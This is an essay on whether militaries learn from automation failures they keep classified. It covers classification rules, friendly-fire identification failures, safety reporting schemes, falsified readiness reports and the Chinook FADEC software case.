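# Whether militaries learn internally from automation failures they keep secret

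## What learning from a secret failure involves

A military automation failure is a harmful or dangerous outcome that an automated function contributed to, whether through a fault, a bad design assumption, or operators who misread the machine or trusted it too much. The standard example is a missile battery shooting down a friendly aircraft. The military usually investigates afterward, and it usually keeps some of the findings secret because an adversary could use them to make the weapon fail again.

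Outsiders therefore see little of what happens after a failure. They may learn that an accident happened and that an inquiry took place, but not whether anyone changed the equipment. A military could in principle hide a failure from the public while telling the people who maintain the weapon. Whether militaries do this in practice is hard to establish, because the full investigation, the maintenance records and the tests after the repair are partly secret. The available evidence consists of public summaries, audits, declassified archives and the occasional failure that recurs in public. Most of it is American, so the American rules come first.

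### Classification and need to know

Those rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The label is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security. Most detailed findings about why a weapon misfired would fit that category.

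To read a classified file, a person needs a security clearance (a favorable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information for official work. Whoever holds the information judges that need. An engineer on another program who does not know a finding exists cannot easily show that she needs it.

Special access programs (SAPs) further restrict information to a short list of named people. Officials may create one only when the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it. Even access by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, can be limited to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone. Dividing secrets so that people cleared for one part cannot see another is called compartmentalization.

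On paper, the order favors sharing. Officials may not classify information to conceal error or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. If only a small part of a document is secret, they should move that part to an addendum where practicable so that the rest can circulate. The order also treats the whole Department of Defense as one agency for sharing information, so an Army finding about a radar stays within one agency when it goes to the Navy.

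Other provisions make lessons harder to share. Anyone who summarizes a classified document must carry over its markings, so a safety bulletin based on a secret report is also secret unless the writer leaves out the sensitive parts. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something new, which could easily apply to a database of weapon failures. The amount of classified material probably makes sharing harder too. According to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), that amount is growing, and officials are looking for easier ways to manage it.

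The public usually gets a summary. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, spent ten months studying the Patriot air-defense system after its crews fired on friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The complete final report is secret, and the public version has about three pages of text and some appendices. In the public version, the task force wrote that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, that the same weakness had shown up in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled that nobody had ever pushed through a robust fix. This version omits how often the equipment failed, in what conditions, and what the Army had already tried. One appendix lists the briefings the task force heard, including one on a ban on data in and out of the theater of war, but gives only their titles. The secret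 version doesn't hold every answer either, because the task force wrote that it often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

### One aircraft, one battery

Suppose an air-defense battery detects an aircraft 80 kilometers away, flying toward it and descending. The radar's computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, motion and assigned identity, and updates it with each radar return. The battery also transmits a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should send back the correct reply. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

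A correct reply nearly confirms that an aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the aircraft may be hostile, or it may be friendly with a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded, or its reply may have been lost. The software then compares the object's speed, height and angle of descent with stored patterns for the threats the battery is meant to shoot down. One of these is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. A fast jet descending steeply toward its base can resemble one. If the match is close enough, the computer changes the track's identity and the crew's screen shows a missile.

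In manual engagement mode, a crew member must order the launch, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless somebody stops it in time. Automatic mode is useful in a heavy missile attack, which leaves no time to deliberate over each target, but it is poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Turning off automatic mode doesn't remove the danger. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter.

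If a battery fires on an aircraft that turns out to be friendly, the investigators might find a faulty transponder, a pattern rule that was too broad, a display that hid the computer's uncertainty, a training course that taught crews to trust the screen, or a missing data link to another radar that had identified the aircraft correctly. An enemy would like to know nearly all of this, especially the pattern rule, since a pilot who knows it can avoid matching it. But the friendly pilots who have to fly past the battery the next day would like to know it too. They probably belong to another service, possibly to another country, and the programmers who could change the rule work for a contractor outside the military.

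### Six questions about any failure

Militaries call a lesson "identified" once someone has written it down, and "learned" only once equipment, training or procedure has changed and someone has checked that the change works. The IFF weakness in the Defense Science Board's summary had been identified in repeated exercises, but no verified fix had followed.

Safety researchers break the path from one state to the other into steps. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, lists reporting, analysis, planning corrective actions, carrying them out and monitoring whether they work, and warns that learning fails unless every step is complete. Adapted to a military that keeps secrets, the steps become six questions:

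1. Did anyone report the failure? A crew that watches a false track vanish by itself may log nothing.
2. Did the finding reach the other units, programs and allies that face the same hazard?
3. Did anyone fix the fault?
4. Did the fix last? Staff rotate and software versions change. ESReDA quotes the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on."
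5. Did anyone measure the result, so that the organization knows the hazard has shrunk and does not merely assume it?
6. Did secrecy change any of these answers?

A fix can involve two kinds of learning, a distinction ESReDA takes from the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, people correct an error without questioning their assumptions, while in double-loop learning they question the assumptions too. Replacing the faulty transponder is single-loop learning. Asking whether a battery should run in automatic mode at all when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly is double-loop learning, and it usually means going to people far above the battery.

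Judging whether secrecy impedes learning requires a comparison with failures that were not secret. ESReDA's guide covers industries such as power generation and transport, where national-security classification mostly plays no part, and it describes the familiar failings of under-reporting, weak follow-up on recommendations, loss of expertise and reluctance to hear bad news. A military that fails to learn from a secret accident might have failed just as badly without the secrecy.

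### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scholars of accidents disagree about how far any organization can make itself safe by learning, with or without secrecy. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his account, dangerous systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a small fault spreads before anyone can step in. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to improvise, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the machine. No organization can fully do both, he argued, so serious accidents will be rare but will keep happening. Backup devices may even increase the danger by adding more parts that interact.

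Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others drew the opposite lesson from organizations that ran hazardous technology with few accidents, above all the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features these researchers look for, including redundancy, authority for the people closest to the danger, continuous training, and learning from accidents and near misses. Jeffrey Ding acknowledges in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that the carrier and submarine communities have excellent safety records. Much of both communities' work is classified, which counts against any claim that secrecy makes learning impossible. The record is less encouraging for weapons in combat. Ding points out that in many of the operations these researchers studied, such as non-combat flying, safety was shielded from competing goals. Dulac, Marais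 and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the school's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to the American nuclear arsenal. According to Purcell's (1999) review of the book, Sagan tested them against the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organization NORAD and the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 near Thule in Greenland. He then used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether the military had learned from its earlier mistakes. His conclusions were much closer to Perrow's. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found close calls that outsiders had never heard of.

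He attributes much of the poor learning to self-interest. In the abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, he wrote that the parochial interests of these organizations' members impair learning from accidents and near-accidents. The book's published description also lists incomprehension, political maneuvering and "even cover-ups" as causes. In a cover-up, someone hides an event for private reasons, such as protecting a career or a budget. The executive order forbids classifying anything for that purpose, but classification can still serve it, and outsiders can't distinguish that use from a legitimate one.

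### Does secrecy help, hurt or hardly matter?

The argument for secrecy is that people who expect punishment or headlines report less and write vaguer reports, so a closed process should get closer to the truth. The premise is sound. ESReDA lists fear of liability and a lack of psychological safety among the underlying causes of failure to learn, and quotes Sagan's view that "the politics of blame" make learning very difficult. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) recounts a study, carried out with Dmitry Chernov, of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters in which people suppressed warning signs. Fear of blame was a recurring reason. A secret report can also name the exact software rule that failed, which a public one usually cannot.

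Classification does not protect a witness the way confidentiality does. A sergeant who made a mistake is mostly afraid of his commander, who has a clearance. A promise about how the military may use his statement protects him. Marking the technical finding Secret does little for him, although it may help a program office write frankly to its own superiors about a weapon that Congress pays for.

Critics of secrecy reply that a lesson is useless to people who cannot read it. The blog post *Secrecy and safety in complex technological systems* (2021) describes two cases. In the first, the historian Richard Rhodes reports the view of the Belarusian physicist and politician Stanislav Shushkevich that Chernobyl was a failure of governance. Soviet power reactors were secret because they could also make military plutonium, and without that secrecy the managers of one station might have heard about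 problems at another. The second case is the space shuttle flight STS-27 in 1988, which carried a spy satellite. The crew could send down only poor encrypted images of the damage to their heat-protection tiles. The post raises the possibility that a fuller reckoning might have helped to save the seven astronauts who died in 2003, when Columbia broke up after a debris strike. Both cases rest on speculation about what would have happened without secrecy. The shuttle case is weaker, because the damaged orbiter landed safely in 1988 and engineers could inspect the tiles on the ground.

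NASA, a civilian agency, also shows that an organization can lose information without classifying it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) traced the 1986 Challenger disaster partly to knowledge scattered among silos that each tended toward secrecy.

That observation leads to the view that secrecy hardly matters, because money, training, turnover and procurement decide what gets fixed. Ding offers the best support for this view, though he writes about the causes of accidents, not secrecy. He argues that military software mostly follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements at the start, contractors build to them, and operators get their say only at the end, when changes are expensive. He cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. His starkest example is the Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American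 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. A timing error in the Patriot missile defense software grew worse the longer the computer ran. The specialists able to correct the error already knew about it and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system so long without a restart.

Secrecy could still delay the repair of a fault that engineers already know about. Such a fault stays in place for lack of money and attention, which often come from outside. ESReDA observes that catastrophes draw in managers, regulators and outside stakeholders and create strong but short-lived pressure for change. A secret failure creates less of that pressure.

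In principle, the three views predict different things. If candor matters most, reports should become more frequent and specific when a service shields them, decline when it opens them up, and lead to repairs. If access matters most, the same fault should recur in units that never received the earlier finding but not in units that did. If money and procurement decide, people with full access should leave known faults unrepaired, and unclassified programs should leave about as many. The IFF problem seems to fit this last pattern, since those who ran the exercises had seen it, but it doesn't show how fast an unclassified program would have acted.

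The cases that reach the public are also a skewed sample, because faults that insiders repaired quietly or that nobody reported leave no public trace. Even when a change is visible, its cause can be unclear. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), a paper about AI developers, discusses revisions to company safety policies, which could show an organization learning or getting used to risk. As a partial test, it suggests checking whether the revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to habituation. A similar test for militaries would check whether new manuals and software versions follow accident findings or follow deployments and budget deadlines. The dates of such changes sometimes become public even when their contents do not.

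## Getting failures reported

The person who sees an automated system go wrong is often the only witness and the one most likely to be blamed. If a radar operator believes the computer's false label on an aircraft but catches the mistake in time, there is no damage and no inquiry, so nobody else learns of it unless she reports it. Military aviation encourages people to report hazards and errors, including their own, through schemes that keep their names out of it.

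Civil aviation supplied the model. Pilots can send reports to NASA, which has no power over their licenses. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. Airlines set up in-house versions, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). According to the U.S. Air Force's *ASAP* page, the service modeled its own program on the airlines' and later adopted the ASAP name.

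### From the cockpit to a hazard notice

The Air Force's procedure is the easiest to follow because its instruction is public. Air Mobility Command (2026), which runs the service's transport and refueling aircraft, publishes the service-wide rules together with its own additions. For example, if the heater on a tanker's airspeed probe fails, the cockpit instruments give false readings, and the crew restores correct readings by resetting a circuit breaker, anyone who saw this may file a report through a mobile app or a website. The form requires the date, the type of aircraft, the wing (the parent unit) and an account of what happened, but the reporter can leave out her name.

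Safety staff first read the report with the reporter's name attached, if one was given. They check whether it describes an accident, whether it falls under an exclusion, and whether someone is already investigating. Then they replace names, call signs, mission numbers and anything else that could identify the crew with bracketed placeholders. They also remove details that could endanger operations, and they have to consider what the report might reveal in combination with others. Under the same rules, they are supposed to avoid heavy redaction, which can get in the way of fixing the hazard.

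If a report has too little detail, a "gatekeeper", one of the few people allowed to know who the reporter is, can call her. Her name may not go outside safety channels unless she agrees or the report falls under an exclusion.

The staff then sort the report by content. A crew mistake with no wider hazard goes to the Scoreboard, a searchable site open to anyone with a military identity card. The site shows the reporter's account and suggested remedy, along with the command's response. A hazard that could hurt the next crew, such as the tanker's faulty heater, also goes into the Air Force's safety database, where an investigating officer writes a hazard report and can recommend a fix. In Air Mobility Command, a committee reviews the reports every week, a working group looks for trends every month, and senior leaders review the results at least twice a year.

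Commanders may not use any of this to discipline the reporter, downgrade her qualifications or monitor her performance. They may send her for extra training, which the rules do not count as punishment. She loses this protection if she deliberately disregarded safety or lied in the report. The Department of Defense's *Aviation Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Programs (AHIRAPs)* (2017) applies those two exceptions to all the services. The Air Force also makes exceptions for crimes, drug and alcohol violations, and breaches of security rules. If the event injured somebody or damaged something, her report becomes an ordinary statement in an accident investigation.

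US military accident investigators can also promise witnesses a safety privilege, which means the military will use their statements only to prevent accidents and will keep them out of disciplinary proceedings and public files. ASAP reports do not have this privilege, and gatekeepers cannot promise it. Someone who files an ASAP report relies instead on a regulation and on her commander's willingness to follow it.

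The Navy and Marine Corps run similar programs alongside older channels. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3750.6R*, an earlier edition of its aviation safety rules, required everyone in naval aviation to report hazards. It also required commands to tell higher authority about any hazard that threatened people outside the unit. The current manual, the U.S. Navy's *Naval Aviation Safety Program* (2024), has one chapter on hazard reports and another on managing the resulting recommendations until they are closed. Naval Safety Command's anonymous form, *Anonymous Safety Reporting (Anymouse)*, has fields for the writer's command, job and years of service, which could be enough to guess the writer's name in a small squadron.

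### Flight recorders and observers

Two other programs collect information that people don't report. In Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance (MFOQA), analysts download data from aircraft recorders, work out what a normal flight looks like, and search for deviations, such as an engine that ran too hot or flaps extended at too high a speed. After a procedure changes, they repeat the analysis to see whether the deviations have become rarer. The recorder shows what happened but not why, so an analyst who needs the reason may contact the aircraft's commander. In Air Mobility Command, only the analyst and one branch chief know what the call is about.

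The other program is the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which a trained observer rides along on ordinary missions and writes down threats, errors and how the crew handled them. Air Mobility Command wants some observers who are not qualified on the aircraft, because they have fewer assumptions about how crews normally fly it. Each observer does 12 to 14 observations over six to eight weeks. The aircraft commander can refuse or end an observation for any reason.

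### The British system

Britain collects its military air safety reports in one database, the Air Safety Information Management System (ASIMS). The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, requires people to report every air safety occurrence. It justifies the rule by quoting the Nimrod Review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The review found a lack of "corporate memory" about related incidents in earlier years.

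People can file occurrence reports in ASIMS anonymously. *Reporting air safety concerns* (2014) offers a separate confidential form for concerns that don't fit the routine system, open to military, civilian and contracted staff. The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1410* also requires units to identify recovery actions and record when they close them. Britain handles blame through what both countries call a "just culture", in which people answer for recklessness but not for honest mistakes. The Authority's *Manual of Air Safety* gives investigators a flowchart for deciding which of the two occurred.

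Both services expect candid reporting to improve safety, but the American scheme is voluntary and protects the reporter's identity, while the British one requires people to report and lets them do so anonymously.

### Testing the candor argument

The argument behind that bet has four premises:

1. People keep quiet because they fear punishment.
2. Confidentiality removes the fear.
3. More reports then arrive.
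4. The military fixes more hazards as a result.

There is good evidence that fear keeps some people quiet, including the study of more than 500 disasters in which people suppressed warnings. An Air Mobility Command article about the program rebuts rumors that a report could lead to a "Q3", the failing grade on a flight evaluation, or a call to the reporter's supervisor. Commanders have fears too. A Navy official told Navy Times, in *Naval aviation trying to fix flawed safety culture*, that only a squadron's own commanding officer received its safety survey results, because the next commander up might use them when ranking squadron commanders.

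Fear is only part of the problem, and a promise of confidentiality doesn't address the other possible causes. *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (The Mobility Forum, 2026), written by the staff who run the mobility program, suggests that submissions may be falling because crews fly fewer hours, don't see the program's value, and face too much paperwork after a flight. It adds that crews often consider an event not "ASAP worthy", and that some wrongly think only the aircraft commander can decide to file.

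It is also doubtful that confidentiality removes the fear where it exists. *Risk Management* (2020), in The Mobility Forum, reports that about a third of ASAP reports arrived without a name, even though the program promised to protect names. It takes this as a sign that some people were uncomfortable, though some may just have skipped an optional box. Either way, the gatekeeper has nobody to call for more information, and staff may have to close the report as "insufficient information." In March 2026 Air Mobility Command added a rule that commanders must not use ASAP information to punish crews and that training records should not show corrective actions from the program. The service-wide instruction already banned punishment, so the command evidently thought the point needed repeating.

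The premise that protecting names increases reporting is the easiest to check, and the figures are mixed. The U.S. Air Force's *How Do I Get ASAP?* counted just over 400 reports in total from the early years of the program, which began in 2009, compared with about 50,000 a year from more than 50 US airlines. The mobility forces alone filed 688 in fiscal year 2024. That is real growth, although the airlines fly far more and the comparison doesn't adjust for it. The following year the mobility forces were on course for about 543, a drop of 21 percent, and the program's staff did not know why. Reports from maintenance crews had been rising, as the title of The Mobility Forum's *Maintenance ASAPs on the Rise* (2023) indicates. Names were protected throughout, so something else must account for much of the change. None of these figures compares similar units with and without protection, which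 a test of the premise would require.

Counting reports can also mislead. Under the *United States Marine Corps Aviation Safety Awareness Program*, crews file a report even when nothing went wrong, marking it "No Event", and one person from each maintenance shift must file too. Totals under this rule mostly measure compliance. But the rule has an advantage over the Air Force's because safety staff can calculate hazards reported per flight. They can also tell a squadron with nothing to report from one that isn't reporting, unless its members mark "No Event" out of habit.

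The weakest premise is that reports lead to repairs. The Air Force requires the office that owns a faulty procedure or piece of equipment to respond in writing, and The Mobility Forum reminds those offices that they cannot choose which reports to answer. But under the service-wide rules, investigators should not hold back the final message on a hazard while they wait for corrective action. This sensibly gets the warning out quickly, but an investigation can close while the hazard remains. The recommendation stays open separately.

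### What the 2020 commission found

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which Congress set up, offers an outside check on the whole system. The cover of its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) lists losses of 224 lives, 186 aircraft and $11.6 billion for fiscal years 2013 to 2020. Commission members visited more than 200 military and civilian organizations, and their chairman thanked the services for unlimited access to units, people and safety data (Cody 2020, *Chairman Cody Opening Statement to HASC Readiness Subcommittee*).

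King (2021), in *The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety 2020 Report*, described the views the commission heard from the flightline as critical and "surprisingly candid". King was Air Mobility Command's chief of flight safety, so his surprise suggests that people spoke more frankly to visitors, who couldn't discipline or promote them, than they had to their own chain of command. That fits the candor argument, but the benefit seems to come from who is listening, and a promise from inside the chain may be a poor substitute for an outside listener.

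The commission's remedies bear on the premise that reporting a problem leads to its repair. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Safety Panel Recommends Flight Hour Increase, Emphasis on Maintenance, Steady Funding* lists those three remedies and a joint safety council to coordinate the services' separate safety centers. A pilot can candidly report that she needs more flying hours, but a hazard working group can't provide them. Problems of this size need a budget decision, and the people who make it may have known about the problem for years.

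### Who said it and what happened

A military can keep a person's name confidential without classifying what happened, and candor requires only that confidentiality. The Scoreboard, for example, shows thousands of possible readers a crew's mistake without naming the crew. A secret inquiry, by contrast, can give its few readers a witness's name along with the software fault.

Protecting secrets can limit what failure reports contain. The British database operates at OFFICIAL, the lowest level of British government classification, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *ASIMS User Manual*, so Secret details about a weapon do not belong in it. The American safety staff remove sensitive operational details before posting reports. This takes little from a report on a failed probe heater, but a report on a misclassified aircraft could lose nearly everything, including the range, the geometry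 and the mode the identification equipment was using, which may be the details an engineer needs.

The Air Force excludes breaches of information security from the protection it gives reporters. Airline programs have no obvious equivalent. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* lists their exclusions as crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. Someone who describes a classified weakness in an ordinary ASAP report to warn others has arguably committed a security breach and could lose protection for that report. A careful operator would use a classified channel, write something vague, or say nothing. The classified channel reaches only people with a clearance and a need to know, which probably leaves out most of the crews who read the Scoreboard.

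### Do published findings cost reports?

If publicity frightened people into silence, the services that publish accident findings should receive fewer reports of failures. The US Air Force runs two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board gathers statements under the privilege, and a separate accident investigation board writes a public report. Britain publishes the reports of its service inquiries, with redactions.

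Publication can't do much to change whether crashes are reported, since a wreck is hard to hide. It could make witnesses more guarded and discourage people from reporting near misses that might later turn up in an inquiry. The Air Force reduces the first risk by keeping privileged statements out of its public reports. The evidence on near misses is indirect. The Air Force was already publishing accident reports when its ASAP began, and it kept publishing them while ASAP reports grew from a few hundred in several years to 688 in one year from one part of the force. Publication did not prevent that growth, though there might have been more without it.

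The British record points the same way. The Nimrod Review was public and criticized individuals by name, which could have discouraged people from reporting failures. Britain responded by setting up the Military Aviation Authority, which made reporting compulsory and gave people an anonymous way to do it. A better test would compare monthly counts of occurrences in ASIMS with the publication dates of major inquiries, to show whether reports dip afterward. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FOI201904827 Information Management MAA Training Data* records a 2019 request for the number of occurrences in ASIMS and a yearly tally of each of the eight outcomes of the just-culture flowchart. On the evidence so far, publishing findings deters few reports as long as witnesses' statements stay protected.

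### What the schemes miss about automation

People can report only the failures they notice, and an automated system can be wrong without any visible sign. For example, a computer may misidentify an aircraft and correct itself before anyone looks at the screen. The British argument for collecting minor reports is that small events give warning of large ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Air Accident Error Prediction* illustrates this with a pyramid that has 600 hazard observations and 30 reportable occurrences beneath every fatal accident. But a software fault may give no such warning if it appears only under a rare combination of speed, height and heading, or if the crew never sees the smaller errors.

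Other faults are visible but too familiar to report. A crew that has reset the same breaker every week for a year probably no longer thinks of it as an event. IFF faults aboard USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down an American fighter in December 2024, also went unreported. The Air Force's rules may encourage this a little, because they steer routine maintenance defects and design ideas that involve no hazard away from ASAP. A warning that sounds falsely twice a day could fall into either group, even though it may lead someone to ignore a real one.

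Crews also develop workarounds, and they are least protected when they report these. The Department of Defense defines intentional disregard for safety as a conscious choice to depart from directives or the flight manual for any purpose other than preserving the aircraft or the people in it. A pilot who switches off an automated function because she thinks it is about to kill her does not meet this definition, but she may if she switches it off on most flights because it is a nuisance. Designers should hear about a function that half the squadron switches off. The observers who ride along are a better way to find such workarounds than any report, because they look for procedures that crews routinely ignore and do not record names.

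MFOQA can find some of the faults that exist only in the data, but it depends on what the recorder stores. It works well for engine temperatures, but to explain why a computer identified a friendly jet as a missile, an analyst would need the sensor inputs, the software version and the score the computer gave to each possible identity. A recorder built to monitor flying would not necessarily store these. The Pentagon's rule also covers only aircraft, including the larger drones, so it excludes Patriot batteries and ships' combat systems, however much data they log.

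Even among aircraft, a command can leave a fleet out of MFOQA if the cost outweighs the benefit. The Air Force's method gives one to ten points each for the aircraft's price, remaining service life, fatality rate and accident rate, and for the cost of installing the system. A total above 19 favors monitoring, and 12 or less counts against it. A drone that costs under $25 million and has killed nobody in accidents gets one point on each of two scales, so it needs 18 of the remaining 30 points to reach 20. The formula makes sense for protecting pilots and expensive airframes, but it gives little weight to odd software behavior in an uncrewed aircraft, which also has no pilot on board to report it.

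## Failures hidden inside the chain of command

Non-punitive reporting protects a mechanic from her commander, but it doesn't protect the commander, who sends his own reports to the people who decide his next promotion. A fault that a crew reports honestly can therefore seem less serious by the time it reaches anyone with the money to fix it.

Several pressures discourage officers from reporting failures. Headquarters summarizes a unit's readiness in a few numbers, such as the share of its aircraft that can fly their missions. An aircraft whose computer occasionally malfunctions counts as either available or not, and the commander who counts it as available looks better. Officers compete for promotion with colleagues who face the same choice, so an honest low score stands out. Program offices also have budgets to protect, because officials decide whether to keep buying a weapon partly on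 how well the early ones work. In the Second World War, the US Navy's ordnance bureau was slow to accept that its secret Mark 6 exploder, and not the submarine crews, was at fault when torpedoes failed. Headquarters also asks for more than units have time to do, and officers get used to certifying work that nobody did.

### Reports that nobody believes

The best evidence concerns those impossible demands. Wong and Gerras (2015) report in *Lying to Ourselves*, a study for the US Army War College, that in 2002 Army directives required 297 days of training a year from company commanders, who had 256 days available. Ten years later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish every mandatory task while preparing to deploy. Units could rarely report a task as undone, so Wong and Gerras reasoned that some reports had to be false.

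"Lying to Ourselves", a 2015 study of the US Army, drew on discussions with scores of officers, including captains at two bases, staff officers in the Pentagon, majors at Fort Leavenworth and former battalion and brigade commanders. Officers tended to deny at first that they had ever sent in a false report. After about 20 minutes they would mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then they gave examples freely. In one nine-man squad, the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. A captain reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, though he expected them all to break down if anyone ordered him to move them. In war zones, some units did not report contact with the enemy because every report required a slide presentation that they considered useless. Another captain altered a distance in a brain-injury report so that a lieutenant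 would not be evacuated during a handover between units.

Pentagon staff officers who received the compliance data told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed it, and one said he used to send in inaccurate data himself. This may be worse for learning than an ordinary cover-up, in which a subordinate knows something his boss does not, because an accurate warning arrives among figures that everyone has learned to discount.

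Officers said that they reported promptly and accurately when troops were under fire or needed evacuation, but cut corners on requirements they thought were "dumb". They disagreed about which requirements those were. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental weapon discharge, while others called that a serious breach. If an automated system behaves oddly but hurts nobody, officers could easily decide not to report it, as the unreported IFF faults aboard USS Gettysburg suggest.

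Wong and Gerras don't count the officers who admitted to false reports, so their study shows how the practice works but not how common it is. Most of their examples involve training and paperwork, and none involves a secret weapon. The examples are still informative because these officers didn't need classification to hide anything. They feared being the only commander to report 85 percent when everyone else had reported 100. Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements, accepting honest reports of 85 percent, and checking minor matters by sampling or audit instead of relying on an officer's signature.

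### The Osprey squadron's maintenance records

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. The Marine Corps lost two in 2000, in an April crash in Arizona that killed 19 people and a December crash in North Carolina that killed four. The December crash was an automation failure. Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, who ran Marine aviation, told reporters the next month that a hydraulic line had rubbed through and a flight-control software problem had then caused the crash (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2001).

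The Marines were open about the software, but one squadron was hiding how often its Ospreys could fly. Its readiness figures mattered because the Pentagon was about to decide on full-rate production. According to the record of a 2001 U.S. House hearing, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had already cautioned that the aircraft's reliability and availability needed more work.

On January 12, 2001, an anonymous letter and an audiotape reached the office of the Secretary of the Navy. The writer, who identified himself as an Osprey mechanic at New River, North Carolina, claimed that for over two years the squadron had reported aircraft as fully mission-capable when they could not fly. He added that the practice had not caused either crash. He or someone else also sent a package to the Naval Air Systems Command, and a reporter at McCorkle's briefing said that *60 Minutes* was about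 to broadcast excerpts from the letter.

The commandant of the Marine Corps sent his inspector general to New River with a small team that included two maintenance experts from San Diego, whose commanding general did not know why the inspector wanted them. By then the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Fred Leberman, had told his superiors to expect the allegations, and they relieved him of command. The commandant soon handed the inquiry to the Pentagon's inspector general to avoid the appearance of bias.

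Burns (2001), in *Officials*, cited three senior Marine Corps officials who said Leberman had admitted telling subordinates to falsify records. Leberman said he had not compromised safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officer Defends Osprey Orders*. An advance summary, described in the Associated Press' *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001), made the inspector general's conclusions public. The falsification ran from December 20, 2000, to January 11, 2001, after both crashes, so it could not have contributed to them. Leberman did it because he perceived pressure from his superiors. Investigators found no evidence that anyone above him had ordered or suggested it, but a few officers at New River had known and done nothing.

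McCorkle denied that anyone had pressured commanders to improve their figures. Both accounts could be true, because Leberman could work out for himself which figure his superiors wanted. He commanded the Marines' only Osprey training squadron, and a second crash had just put the program at risk.

The inspector general and the mechanic disagreed about how long the falsification went on. In November 2000, another Marine general had told reporters that the Osprey's readiness rate had risen from 57 to 73 percent since its operational tests. If the falsification lasted two years, as the mechanic said, that improvement is doubtful, but by the inspector general's dates it came before the falsification began. An audit later that year suggests that overstated readiness was not limited to New River. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2001),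 Navy auditors found that 9 of 15 Marine aviation squadrons had overstated their readiness, though some may have done so by mistake.

The Marine Corps charged eight men, who chose administrative hearings over a trial. AIN's *Officers found liable in Marine Osprey inquiry* (2007) lists the outcomes. Leberman received a punitive letter of reprimand for dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer, though the general who heard the cases cleared him of making false official statements. Colonel James Schleining, who commanded the air group, also received a punitive letter because he should have known about the false reports. A captain was found liable but not punished. The general commanding the wing and four others were cleared.

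### The Chinook's engine software

On June 2, 1994, a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland. The crash killed the crew of four and 25 passengers from Northern Ireland's security and intelligence services. Nobody has established the cause. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage.

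The helicopter was a Mark 2, a recently upgraded model whose engines were managed by a computer, the Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC). *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 1993 military testers at Boscombe Down could not support the aircraft's release into service, partly because they could not verify the FADEC software or adequately quantify its unpredictable performance. They wrote of an "unquantifiable risk". To reduce it, they recommended that crews run extra checks before flight, keep the helicopter's weight below 18 tonnes so that it could land on one engine, land as soon as possible if an engine behaved strangely, and be aware that the "Engine Fail" warning could be false.

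Sir Donald Spiers, the official responsible for the release, made these recommendations mandatory and released the aircraft in November 1993. The testers' warning therefore went up the chain and reached crews as a set of operating limits. The testers stopped flying the Mark 2 more than once while the manufacturers answered technical questions. The campaign website *Chinook ZD576 Mull of Kintyre 2 June 1994* dates one halt to March and April 1994 and another to the day before the crash. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents families of the dead, argues that a helicopter grounded by the RAF's own testing center should not have been in the air. Philip's panel considered such halts normal in a test program and wrote that squadrons could go on flying within the published limits. That is reasonable when a fault depends on weight or icing, but such limits give less protection against software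 that might malfunction at any time.

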